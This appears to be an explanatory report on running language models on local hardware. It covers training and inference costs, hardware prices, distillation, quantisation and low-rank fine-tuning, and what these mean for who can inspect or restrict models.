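# Who can inspect or restrict AI models running on local hardware

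## Where a model can run, and what it means to inspect, modify or restrict it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Some, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centres, and users reach them over the internet. Others run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card, with no connection to the company that made them. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a preprint on these local models, argues that policymakers have written their rules for the big cloud providers and that those rules fail once a model runs on private machines. How far that is true depends on the model, where it runs and the kind of control involved.

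### Weights, training and inference

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides an AI model into an architecture, which lays out the calculations; parameters, the numbers used in them; and the code that runs the model. Nearly all the parameters are weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that a weight sets how much one part of the input counts towards the result, and that together the weights hold what the model has learned. A model with 32 billion parameters is mid-sized today. At two bytes per number, its weights take up 64 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

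Training sets the model's weights. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the program a huge amount of text, cut into tokens (a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one). At each point the program predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. If the 32-billion-parameter model is trained on 36 trillion tokens, that is more than a thousand tokens for every weight. Developers then add shorter rounds of training to make the model follow instructions and decline harmful requests. After that, the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model further.

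Inference means running the finished model. The software splits the user's prompt into tokens and uses the stored weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This doesn't alter the weights or require the training data or the developer's cooperation, so anyone with the weights, the code and a machine with enough memory can run the model. A model of modest size can run outside the data centres needed to train large ones.

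### Four arrangements

Two facts separate the ways of running a model: who physically holds the weights, and whose machine receives the prompts.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Whose machine receives the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | The developer, on servers it owns or rents | The developer's |
| Open-weight model on a third party's servers | The host, and anyone else with a copy | The host's |
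| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | The user, and anyone else with a copy | The user's |
| Closed on-device model | The vendor, and the user's device under the vendor's management | The user's |

Claude is a hosted closed model. Anthropic, its developer, keeps the weights, and users send their prompts to a service that Anthropic oversees. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* partly credits this closed system for Anthropic's discovery that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them. However, a company whose hosted model receives a prompt may not be able to read it later. Apple runs its largest model on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, inside a system it calls Private Cloud Compute, and promises that the system does not store users'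 data or share it with anyone, including Apple.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A large recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot sells access to K3 through its own service, but any company with the hardware can set up a rival service. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) offers K3 under its own terms of service and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. *AI Goes Off the Grid* likewise notes that DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, need not run on DeepSeek's servers in China. The host runs the machine and receives the prompts, as Anthropic does with Claude. Another company may relay requests between the user and the host. Moonshot's licence for K3 mentions businesses that do this with models on other people's servers, and they handle prompts without holding any weights.

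A user who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can keep their prompts on that hardware. The user may be a hobbyist with a graphics card or a bank with a server room. Either can download the weights once, usually from a public repository such as Hugging Face, and then disconnect from the internet. Confidentiality is a common reason to run models locally. *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites researchers who used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports.

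A closed on-device model differs from the other cases because the user has the weights but the vendor has not published them. Apple ships a 3-billion-parameter model, and a 20-billion-parameter one for its more capable devices. Google's equivalent, Gemini Nano, is available on over 140 million Android devices, according to Google (2026). It also comes with the Chrome browser on desktop computers, where its weights are an ordinary file. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes how its reporter found "weights.bin", a little over 4 gigabytes, in a normally hidden folder on a Mac.

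Having a model's file on one's own disk gives only limited control over it. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and downloads a larger or smaller variant to suit, or nothing if the machine is too weak. It also checks for a new version at start-up and replaces the whole model in the background. When disk space runs low, it deletes the model, even in the middle of a session. Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) notes that users who don't want the download can switch it off in Chrome's settings and then delete the folder.

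Even when a model runs on the user's device, others may see the exchange. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) documents how a website can send requests to the model inside the visitor's browser. The website's code writes the prompt, receives the answer and controls what happens to it next.

### Local, open-weight and open source

"Local", "open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A local model runs on hardware its user controls. An open-weight model has weights that are available to download. An open-source model must come with more than its weights, and under less restrictive terms.

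Gemini Nano is closed but runs locally, while Kimi K3 is open-weight but too large for nearly everybody to run locally. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's documentation page for the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. No ordinary home computer has nearly that much working memory.

Enthusiasts still try to run very large models on their own hardware. MindStudio, a software vendor, describes a test on a cluster of linked Mac Studio desktops, at about $16,000 each, which produced around 14.7 tokens a second. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application, against roughly 15 minutes for a cloud service running other models. A machine with too little memory can also leave the weights on disk and fetch only those that each token needs. Willison (2026) relays a report of an earlier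 Kimi model, with 1 trillion parameters, running this way on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory, and of another large model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. K3 would be harder to run this way because it uses 104 billion parameters for each token, about three times the earlier model's 32 billion. "Too large for a home computer" therefore means too slow or too expensive to be worth it, and that limit changes over time.

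Meta's Llama models show the difference between open weights and open source. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights. The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers who cannot share the data must still describe it fully. The Decoder singles out this data requirement and reports that Llama falls short of the definition. OSPO Alliance (2025), in slides explaining the definition, lists Llama among many commercial models that do not comply and OLMo as one that does. Someone with Llama's weights can run and retrain the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it was trained on.

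A licence can also fail the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that people may use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Moonshot's licence requires a company that sells access to K3 to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. K3 is therefore not open source by that definition, although CBS News suggests that Kimi can be both open-weight and open source. Willison (2025) had already called an earlier Kimi model "open weights but not open source" because of a milder condition, which only required large businesses to display the model's name.

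The weights matter most for control. Özcan and colleagues explain that anyone who has them can repurpose the model, whatever else the developer withholds, and that licence terms forbidding misuse are hard to enforce.

### Inspecting, modifying and restricting

*Inspecting a model* means examining the model itself. Someone with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, while someone with white-box access can read and run the weights. White-box access requires the model's architecture and code as well as a copy of the weights. Without them, Chrome's weights file, for example, is only a very long list of numbers.

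*Inspecting a model's use* means seeing what people ask it and how it responds. A researcher with K3 on a server can study all 2.8 trillion parameters without learning what someone else did with another copy. A police officer who finds saved conversations on a seized laptop can see what its owner asked, but may know nothing about how the model works. Arguments about "transparency" in AI often shift between inspecting a model and inspecting its use.

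*Modifying a model*, strictly, means changing its weights. The usual way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. Adding weights also counts. For its proofreading feature, Chrome downloads a small extra set of weights and applies them to Gemini Nano to specialise it. Anyone who runs a model can far more easily change the ordinary software around the weights, including standing instructions placed before each conversation, filters that check prompts and answers, and a setting for how freely the program picks among probable tokens. For example, a website that calls Gemini Nano can write its own opening instructions and choose a setting from "most-predictable" to "most-creative" without changing the weights.

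The distinction matters because only some of the safeguards that make a model or service decline harmful requests are trained into the weights. The others are filters and monitoring on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them.

*Restricting* can mean any of three acts, and they happen at different times:

- Preventing release comes before any copies are out. A developer can decide to keep its weights private, or a government can forbid publication.
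- Withdrawing access means cutting off people who already have it. Anthropic does this when it closes an account, and Chrome does it when it deletes Gemini Nano from a computer. Somebody has to have a switch to throw.
- Punishing use comes after the event, through a court, a fine or a claim for breach of licence. It needs no switch, but somebody must first find out what happened and who did it, so it depends on being able to inspect use.

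A law that does one of these may not help with the others. For instance, Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that the Chinese military used Llama models anyway. The prohibition gave Meta grounds to complain but no way to take the weights back.

### Developers, users, regulators and the companies between them

Developers train models and decide how to release them. Users run models or send prompts to them. Regulators are public authorities, such as the European Union's AI Office, that write and enforce rules. A user who fine-tunes someone else's model and passes on the result also becomes a developer of sorts, usually called a downstream modifier.

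Other companies often stand between the three. *Beyond the Binary* puts developers and the platforms that distribute their models in one group, "builders and enablers". That works for a list of recommendations, but it obscures that the two may want different things and hold different powers. NVIDIA can close an account on its K3 service without consulting Moonshot, while Moonshot's power over a host comes from a contract. Hugging Face can take a model off its site. If a developer builds a model into an app, an app store can refuse the app or stop offering it.

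An employer can also be one of these intermediaries. Chrome removes Gemini Nano when a company's computer policy disables the feature, so an employee using an office computer may not be the user who controls the hardware.

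## What it costs to train a model and what it costs to run one

The developer pays once for the computation to train a model, and whoever runs it pays for the computation to process each token. A model that took thousands of data-centre chips to train can therefore run on one gaming card. Two formulas give the difference in computation using only the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

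### Counting the arithmetic

Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To process a token, the program multiplies each weight by a number derived from the input and adds the result to a running total. This takes two operations per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

Training needs more. Once the model has made its prediction, the training procedure works backwards through the calculation to find out how much each weight contributed to the error. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of forecasting how models improve with scale, puts the cost of this backward pass at twice that of the forward pass. The total is 2N + 4N, or 6N, for each token of training text:

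- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, use the same two figures and call them the standard approximation.

The number of parameters cancels when one formula is divided by the other, so a model of any size has to process three times as many tokens as it was trained on before running it has used as much computing as training it. For the example model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, that is 108 trillion tokens. One gaming card producing 110 tokens a second, a speed worked out below, would take about 31,000 years to process that many. A million such cards, each busy for an hour a day, would take nine months. Running a model can therefore use more computing in total than training it, even if each user needs very little.

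### Training the example model

The real model closest to the example is Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released with open weights in April 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on about 36 trillion tokens of text. The first stage used over 30 trillion tokens of general text, the second used about 5 trillion weighted towards science, mathematics and code, and the third used hundreds of billions from long documents. The first formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion, or about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a little under the 10^25 FLOP above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

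The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds a term for this work, 2 × layers × attention width × context length. For Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers and an attention width of 8,192, the term adds about 7% to the formula's result at 4,096 tokens, the text length the Qwen team used for nearly all the training. At 32,768 tokens it adds more than 50%. The short formula therefore works well for training but gives too low a figure for long conversations.

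The dollar cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work and the hourly price of using them. An NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can in theory do about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training. A more realistic rate is 4 × 10^14, because chips in a large run are idle much of the time until data or results from other chips arrive. At that rate the job takes 4.8 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). A single H100 would need nearly 550 years, and 4,000 of them would need 50 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the job costs just under $10 million.

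Two dollars an hour is now a low price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 for completed rentals at smaller cloud companies and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. At those rates, the example would cost $13 million or $17 million. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, one of those cloud companies, raised its on-demand rate to $4.50 on 1 October. That would bring the cost to nearly $22 million. A customer renting 4,000 chips for weeks would negotiate a price below the on-demand rate, so the low end is more likely.

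All of these figures cover a single training run that works the first time. The Qwen team also ran experiments to choose its training settings and tested mixtures of data on small models. It used one model to extract text from PDF files and others to write synthetic text, which together came to trillions of tokens. After the main run, the team did further rounds of training for reasoning and for following instructions. With failed runs, salaries and the cost of collecting and cleaning the data included, the full cost of producing such a model for the first time must be well above $10 million, though it is hard to say from outside how far above.

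### Why developers overtrain small models

The example model was trained on 1,125 tokens per parameter, far more than would make sense if the only aim were the best model for a given amount of training compute. The best-known study of that problem, published by DeepMind researchers in 2022, led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP would train a model of about 240 billion parameters on 4.8 trillion tokens. Even heavily compressed, its weights would take up 120 gigabytes.

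Sardana and colleagues explain why a developer might still choose the smaller model. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given quality when the developer also pays for inference. In one case, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead cuts the lifetime total by 17%, because the savings on inference exceed the cost of the extra training.

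The researchers also trained 47 small models to check that the method works with so much training data per parameter. Quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and up to 1,000 in the larger ones they tested, though more slowly than earlier formulas predicted. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so the evidence for bigger models is indirect.

Developers train small models for longer to save money on their own servers. But a model that is cheap to serve also fits on other people's hardware, and if the developer publishes the weights, those people get the benefit of the extra training for free. For example, the Qwen team released Qwen3-32B under a permissive licence, so its users pay nothing towards its training.

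### Larger training runs

The developers of the largest closed models do not publish the parameter and token counts used in the formula, so outsiders can only estimate what those models cost. But the cost of a given amount of compute is easy to calculate. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply, takes about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s, which costs $190 million at $2.74 an hour. The run would take about a month on 100,000 chips.

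Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Assuming Moonshot trained it on as much text as Qwen3, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a rental cost of about $43 million. Training it would then have taken three times as much compute as the example, for a model nearly ninety times as large (see mixture-of-experts below).

Companies spend far more on computing than any such run costs. In September 2026, Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. That would pay for the example's training run about 3,000 times. But the chips will last for years and will be used to serve users and run experiments as well as to train models, so dividing a company's spending by the number of models it releases would greatly overstate what each one cost to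 train.

### Running the example at home

A home user's first problem is memory. The example model's weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, twice what the largest gaming card holds. The usual remedy is quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits the weights shrink to 16 gigabytes, though actual files are somewhat larger because the software keeps some weights at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on Hugging Face, lists a 31-billion-parameter model at 17 gigabytes, so about 18 is realistic for the example. The post puts the quality lost to quantisation at 1 to 3 points on an index where the best models for a laptop score about 47.

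The program also needs memory for the conversation, because it stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recalculating them. In Qwen3-32B, these results consist of two sets of numbers for each of 64 layers, and each set has 8 groups of 128 numbers. (The group size comes from *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on educational testing that describes the Qwen3 models.) At two bytes a number, each token takes 0.26 megabytes. A conversation of 32,768 tokens takes 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a 32-gigabyte card beside the weights. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, the most the model accepts, needs about 34 gigabytes, which is more than the card has.

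Speed depends on how fast the card can read its memory. For every token, the processor has to fetch all the weights from memory, because the small store on the processor itself cannot hold them. It has to finish each token before starting the next, since each token depends on the last. The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, can move about 1.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so a model with 16 gigabytes of weights can generate at most about 110 tokens a second on it.

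Memory speed limits how fast a card can generate tokens. Each token takes 64 billion FLOP, so a card that manages 10^14 FLOP a second could generate about 1,500 tokens a second if the weights arrived from memory fast enough. Because they arrive more slowly than that, most of the card's computing power sits idle.

The ceiling is 100 tokens a second with an 18-gigabyte file, and under 70 when the program must also fetch 32,768 tokens of conversation. Real speeds are lower. The Hugging Face post reports that speeds drop by 30 to 50% on Apple laptops once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens. Programs read a prompt much faster than they write an answer, because the whole prompt is available from the start and they can use each weight on many tokens at once.

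Even so, this is faster than anyone reads. A 500-token answer takes about five seconds. A million tokens, the length of several long novels, takes two and a half hours. If the card draws 600 watts and electricity is 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, generating them costs about 30 cents in electricity.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The example is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Most of the largest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models. In these, many layers contain a large set of alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The larger Qwen3 models have 128 experts in each such layer and use 8 at a time. The router learns during training which experts to use, and it chooses again at every such layer and for every token. Individual experts don't correspond to subjects such as law or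 chemistry.

The total number of parameters in such a model determines how much memory it takes, since any expert might be used for the next token. The number of active parameters, those used for a given token, determines how much computing it takes. The flagship Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Putting the active number into the training formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the flagship took less computing to train than the 32-billion-parameter dense model, although it has about seven times as many weights.

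On home hardware, the same mixture-of-experts design trades memory for speed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and takes up 63 gigabytes. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that it generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on a high-end Apple laptop, where a dense model with 70 billion parameters generated 8 to 12. The laptop had to fetch about 40 gigabytes for each token with the dense model, but fetches only a few with gpt-oss-120B.

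Heavier quantisation lets a larger model fit in the same memory. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, would need 142 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A programmer published an 81-gigabyte version that stores most of the experts at about 2 bits per weight and the more sensitive weights at 8. The published scores for such models usually come from the full-precision version, which performs a little better than the one a laptop owner runs.

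### What the hardware costs

The table gives rough limits for late 2026, based on 4 bits per weight and a quarter of the memory left free for the conversation and other programs. Phones need more free memory because the apps and the operating system share the same memory as the model. For mixture-of-experts models, the limit applies to total parameters.

| Hardware | Memory | Largest model, in parameters | Price |
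|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 to 16 GB | About 3 to 8 billion | Usually already owned |
| Mid-range gaming card (RTX 5060 Ti) | 16 GB | 24 billion | $761 |
| Top gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 48 billion | $5,000 to $6,500 |
| Workstation card (RTX PRO 6000) | 96 GB | 144 billion | Rent up about 65% since January |
| Top Apple laptop (M5 Max) | 128 GB | 192 billion | The most expensive MacBook Pro |
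| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 960 billion | About $22 an hour to rent |

The price of the RTX 5090 has risen quickly since NVIDIA launched it at $1,999 in January 2025. By autumn 2026, the cheapest one in the United States was $4,999, up from $2,250 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The mid-range price in the table comes from the same article. A little later, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* reported that the big American retailers had none left and that third-party sellers were asking at least $6,549. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3-32B among the models that run on this card, but its price of "under $2500" is out of date. The price of renting the workstation card has risen about 65% since January, according to figures from the venture capital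 firm Andreessen Horowitz that Asianet Newsable reports.

Cheaper cards have gone up in price too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price in ten countries, found that graphics cards cost 35% more in early November than three months before.

The cause is a shortage of memory chips, much of it due to demand from AI data centres. Their processors use fast memory called HBM, which is made from the same silicon wafers as the memory in laptops and gaming cards. HBM earns more, so manufacturers have shifted production towards it. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites projections that AI data centres will take about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, this year. It also cites JP Morgan's forecast that DRAM prices will have risen by 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. The chairman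 of SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make nearly all DRAM, expects production to trail demand until at least 2030. The head of the computer maker Acer, however, thinks prices could level off next year as cheap Chinese memory arrives.

The shortage has raised the price of cards for running models at home more than the price of renting chips to train them. Training the example cost nearly 5,000 times as much as the card needed to run it when the card was $1,999 and a GPU-hour was $2. At $6,549 and $2.74, it costs about 2,000 times as much. $6,549 is a lot for a household, and the cheaper cards hold smaller models. Anyone who bought a card before prices rose is unaffected and can load newer models onto it as developers release them.

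Much of the recent improvement came from the models. The maximum memory in Apple's MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes from 2024 to 2026, while the best open-weight model that fits in it got far better.

### Long reasoning and many agents

Running a model is cheap for one person having one conversation. It costs more when the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, tries a problem a hundred times and keeps the best attempt, or runs as many copies, called agents, that each do part of a task.

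*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Yet the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length to produce better answers. Running some models on a single test of programming ability cost thousands of dollars.

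Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Someone running a model at home benefits from the better algorithms but, at present graphics card prices, gets little of the rest.

The computation needed to run a model grows with the number of attempts it makes at a problem. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gives a formula that adds the computation for reading the prompt once to the computation for every token of every attempt. If the example model makes a hundred attempts at a problem, each 8,000 tokens long, it uses about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which is still less than a hundred-millionth of the training run. The home user is limited instead by time and memory.

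A data centre does better than a gaming card because it can batch more conversations together, fetching each weight once and using it for all of them. Each conversation needs its own working memory, about 2 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens, and a gaming card holding an 18-gigabyte model has room for only six. Running six at a time, the card would need nearly 40 minutes for the hundred attempts. A rented server with eight H100s has room for all of them at once, and could finish in under a minute and a half for about 50 cents. These estimates assume theoretical maximum speeds for both machines and ignore the time the eight chips spend exchanging data.

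The difference grows with the number of agents. A thousand agents with 8,000 tokens of context each would fit on four such servers, at about $88 an hour. Running them on gaming cards would take 167 cards and cost more than $1 million. Agents that work for hours often have far more than 8,000 tokens of context, which puts the small machine at a greater disadvantage.

A home card is also switched off most of the time. Spread over three years of constant use, the price of a $6,549 card that writes 110 tokens a second adds about 60 cents to the cost of a million tokens. The full server costs about 54 cents per million tokens, including electricity. But if the owner uses the card for an hour a day, its price adds $15 per million tokens. Data centres avoid this by using the idle hours to serve other customers.

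Mixture-of-experts models further widen the gap between home users and data centres. A home user has to buy enough memory for all the experts but uses only a few at a time, while a data centre with many customers keeps most of them in use. Kimi K3's weights alone need more memory than two of those eight-chip servers have.

People can still run long jobs on their own hardware. A graphics card left on overnight can generate about three million tokens, which is enough for many purposes, including harmful ones. But people who need thousands of agents, or answers in minutes, have good reason to rent hardware. They can still choose an open-weight model, but their prompts then go to a machine someone else owns.

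## How abilities pass from large models to small ones

A small model can learn from a large one through distillation, in which a developer trains the smaller "student" model on the output of the larger "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that the leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Distillation is disputed when the teacher belongs to someone else.

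### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

In ordinary training, each position in a text has one correct answer. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model is scored at the last word only on the probability it gave to "Canberra", so "Sydney" and "banana" are treated as equally wrong.

A teacher's probabilities contain more information. The teacher might give Canberra 80%, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%, and a student trained to match those numbers also learns which mistakes are plausible. The training procedure works by reducing a number called the loss, which at each position is:

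- loss = − Σ p(i) × log q(i)

Here p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.81 if the student starts with 50%, 40% and 10% for the three cities. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities before comparing them, which gives the teacher's less likely choices more influence.

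This method needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary (about 150,000 for the Qwen models) at every position in the text. In practice, the developer has to run the teacher directly, and both models should divide text into the same tokens. A company that owns both models can easily meet both requirements. Alibaba, for example, used Qwen3-32B and its larger flagship as teachers for the smaller Qwen3 models.

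The other method uses only the text the teacher generates. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest as if a person had written them. The loss at each position is then −log q for the one token the teacher generated. This discards most of the information in the teacher's probabilities, but it works with any teacher that returns text, including a hosted closed model.

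*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It describes a case from November 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

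A teacher model's answers are most useful for training a student model when they include the reasoning the teacher wrote before its conclusion, because the student can then learn the intermediate steps. Partly to prevent this, OpenAI and Anthropic usually show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning.

### What distillation costs

DeepSeek trained its best-known distilled models on about 800,000 answers. At 5,000 tokens each, they would total 4 billion tokens, and training the 32-billion-parameter example model on them would take 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1/9,000 of the compute used in the model's original training. An H100 working at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second would need 533 hours, which would cost about $1,070 at $2 an hour or $1,460 at $2.74. Developers usually train on a set this small two or three times, and each pass adds the same cost.

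The teacher's answers can cost far more than the training. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing Fortune, puts the price of Anthropic's Fable model at $50 per million output tokens, so four billion tokens would cost $200,000. A small open-weight teacher is much cheaper. If the example model itself wrote the answers on a rented server, they would cost about $2,200 at the 54 cents per million tokens estimated earlier.

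Distillation requires a student model that already has a good command of language and knows a lot about the world. Training a model to that point costs about $10 million. Distillation is cheap for outsiders because they can download an open-weight model that has already had this training.

### DeepSeek's R1 and its successors

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, far too many for a personal machine. It also released six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers.

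The table gives scores compiled by Epoch AI on two multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions and MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of subjects.

| Model | Date | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's own version | September 2024 | 47 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 62 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 48 | 74 |
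| Qwen3-8B distilled from an updated R1 | May 2025 | 61 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | October 2024 | 60 | 77 |
| o1 (closed) | December 2024 | 75 | 84 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 15 points higher on GPQA than Alibaba's own version of the model, and about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model from three months earlier. It scored lower than its teacher, for which DeepSeek reported 71.5. Four months later, a student with only 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a high-end phone, did almost as well as the 32-billion-parameter one.

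It is harder to say how much of this ability came from R1. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on just 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning. Their model, s1.1-32B, scored 63.6 on GPQA, slightly higher than the model DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 answers. A thousand examples can't teach a model much science, so the student probably already had the knowledge and learned to work through a problem at length before answering. The much smaller gain on MMLU-Pro, where recall matters more, fits that explanation.

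The 2026 successor closest in size is Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released in April. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives it a score of 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with ten times as many parameters, scores 47. The post attributes the smaller model's performance to better training data, better reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check) and training on written-out reasoning.

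Anthropic claims some of that data came from Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic accuses Alibaba of turning Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But the exchanges Anthropic counted took place between May and July, so they cannot have contributed to a model that came out in April. They could have been used to train later versions, and Alibaba may have collected other data earlier.

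### Quantisation

Distillation gives a small model new abilities, while quantisation makes an existing model take up less memory. A common quantisation method splits the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block. It divides each weight by its block's scale and rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7, which takes 4 bits to store. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 becomes 3, and the program reads it back as 0.03. The scale takes 16 bits, which adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight.

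Rounding introduces a small error into every calculation. At 4 bits, the errors largely cancel out, so the model loses little quality. At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values within its block, and the errors grow quickly. A developer can largely avoid the problem by preparing the model for low precision during training. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in a 4-bit format, so a laptop owner runs the same weights as a hosting company.

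### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a whole model takes much more memory than running it. For each weight, the standard procedure stores a high-precision copy, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections, which together take up about 16 bytes. That comes to 512 gigabytes for the example model, most of the memory in a server with eight H100s.

Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The weights of a model are arranged in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the program uses this instead:

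- W + B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. r, called the rank, is small, often between 8 and 64. One of the matrices in Qwen3-32B has 8,192 rows and 5,120 columns, or 42 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together have about 213,000 weights, or 0.5% as many. Only B and A need the extra storage, and the original weights can stay in 4-bit form. Fine-tuning a model of this size can then fit on a 32-gigabyte gaming card if the training texts are not too long.

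Low-rank fine-tuning reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. Each token still passes forward and backward through the whole model, but the program no longer calculates updates to the original weights. This lowers the computation from 6 to about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token. A card that performs 10^14 FLOP a second would take just under two hours to train the example model on a thousand 5,000-token answers, and two months to train it on 800,000.

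A low-rank addition can change each matrix in only a limited number of directions, but this is usually enough to teach a model a style, an output format or a narrow task. Full fine-tuning works better for teaching a large amount of new material, but it does more damage to the model's existing abilities. Low-rank additions are small files that a program can swap in and out, like the extra weights Chrome uses for proofreading.

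### How far models on personal devices lag

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long models that run on one gaming graphics card take to match the best models of any kind. It limited models to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, assuming 4-bit weights and a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. It then drew a trend line through the best scores in each group and measured the average distance between the two lines.

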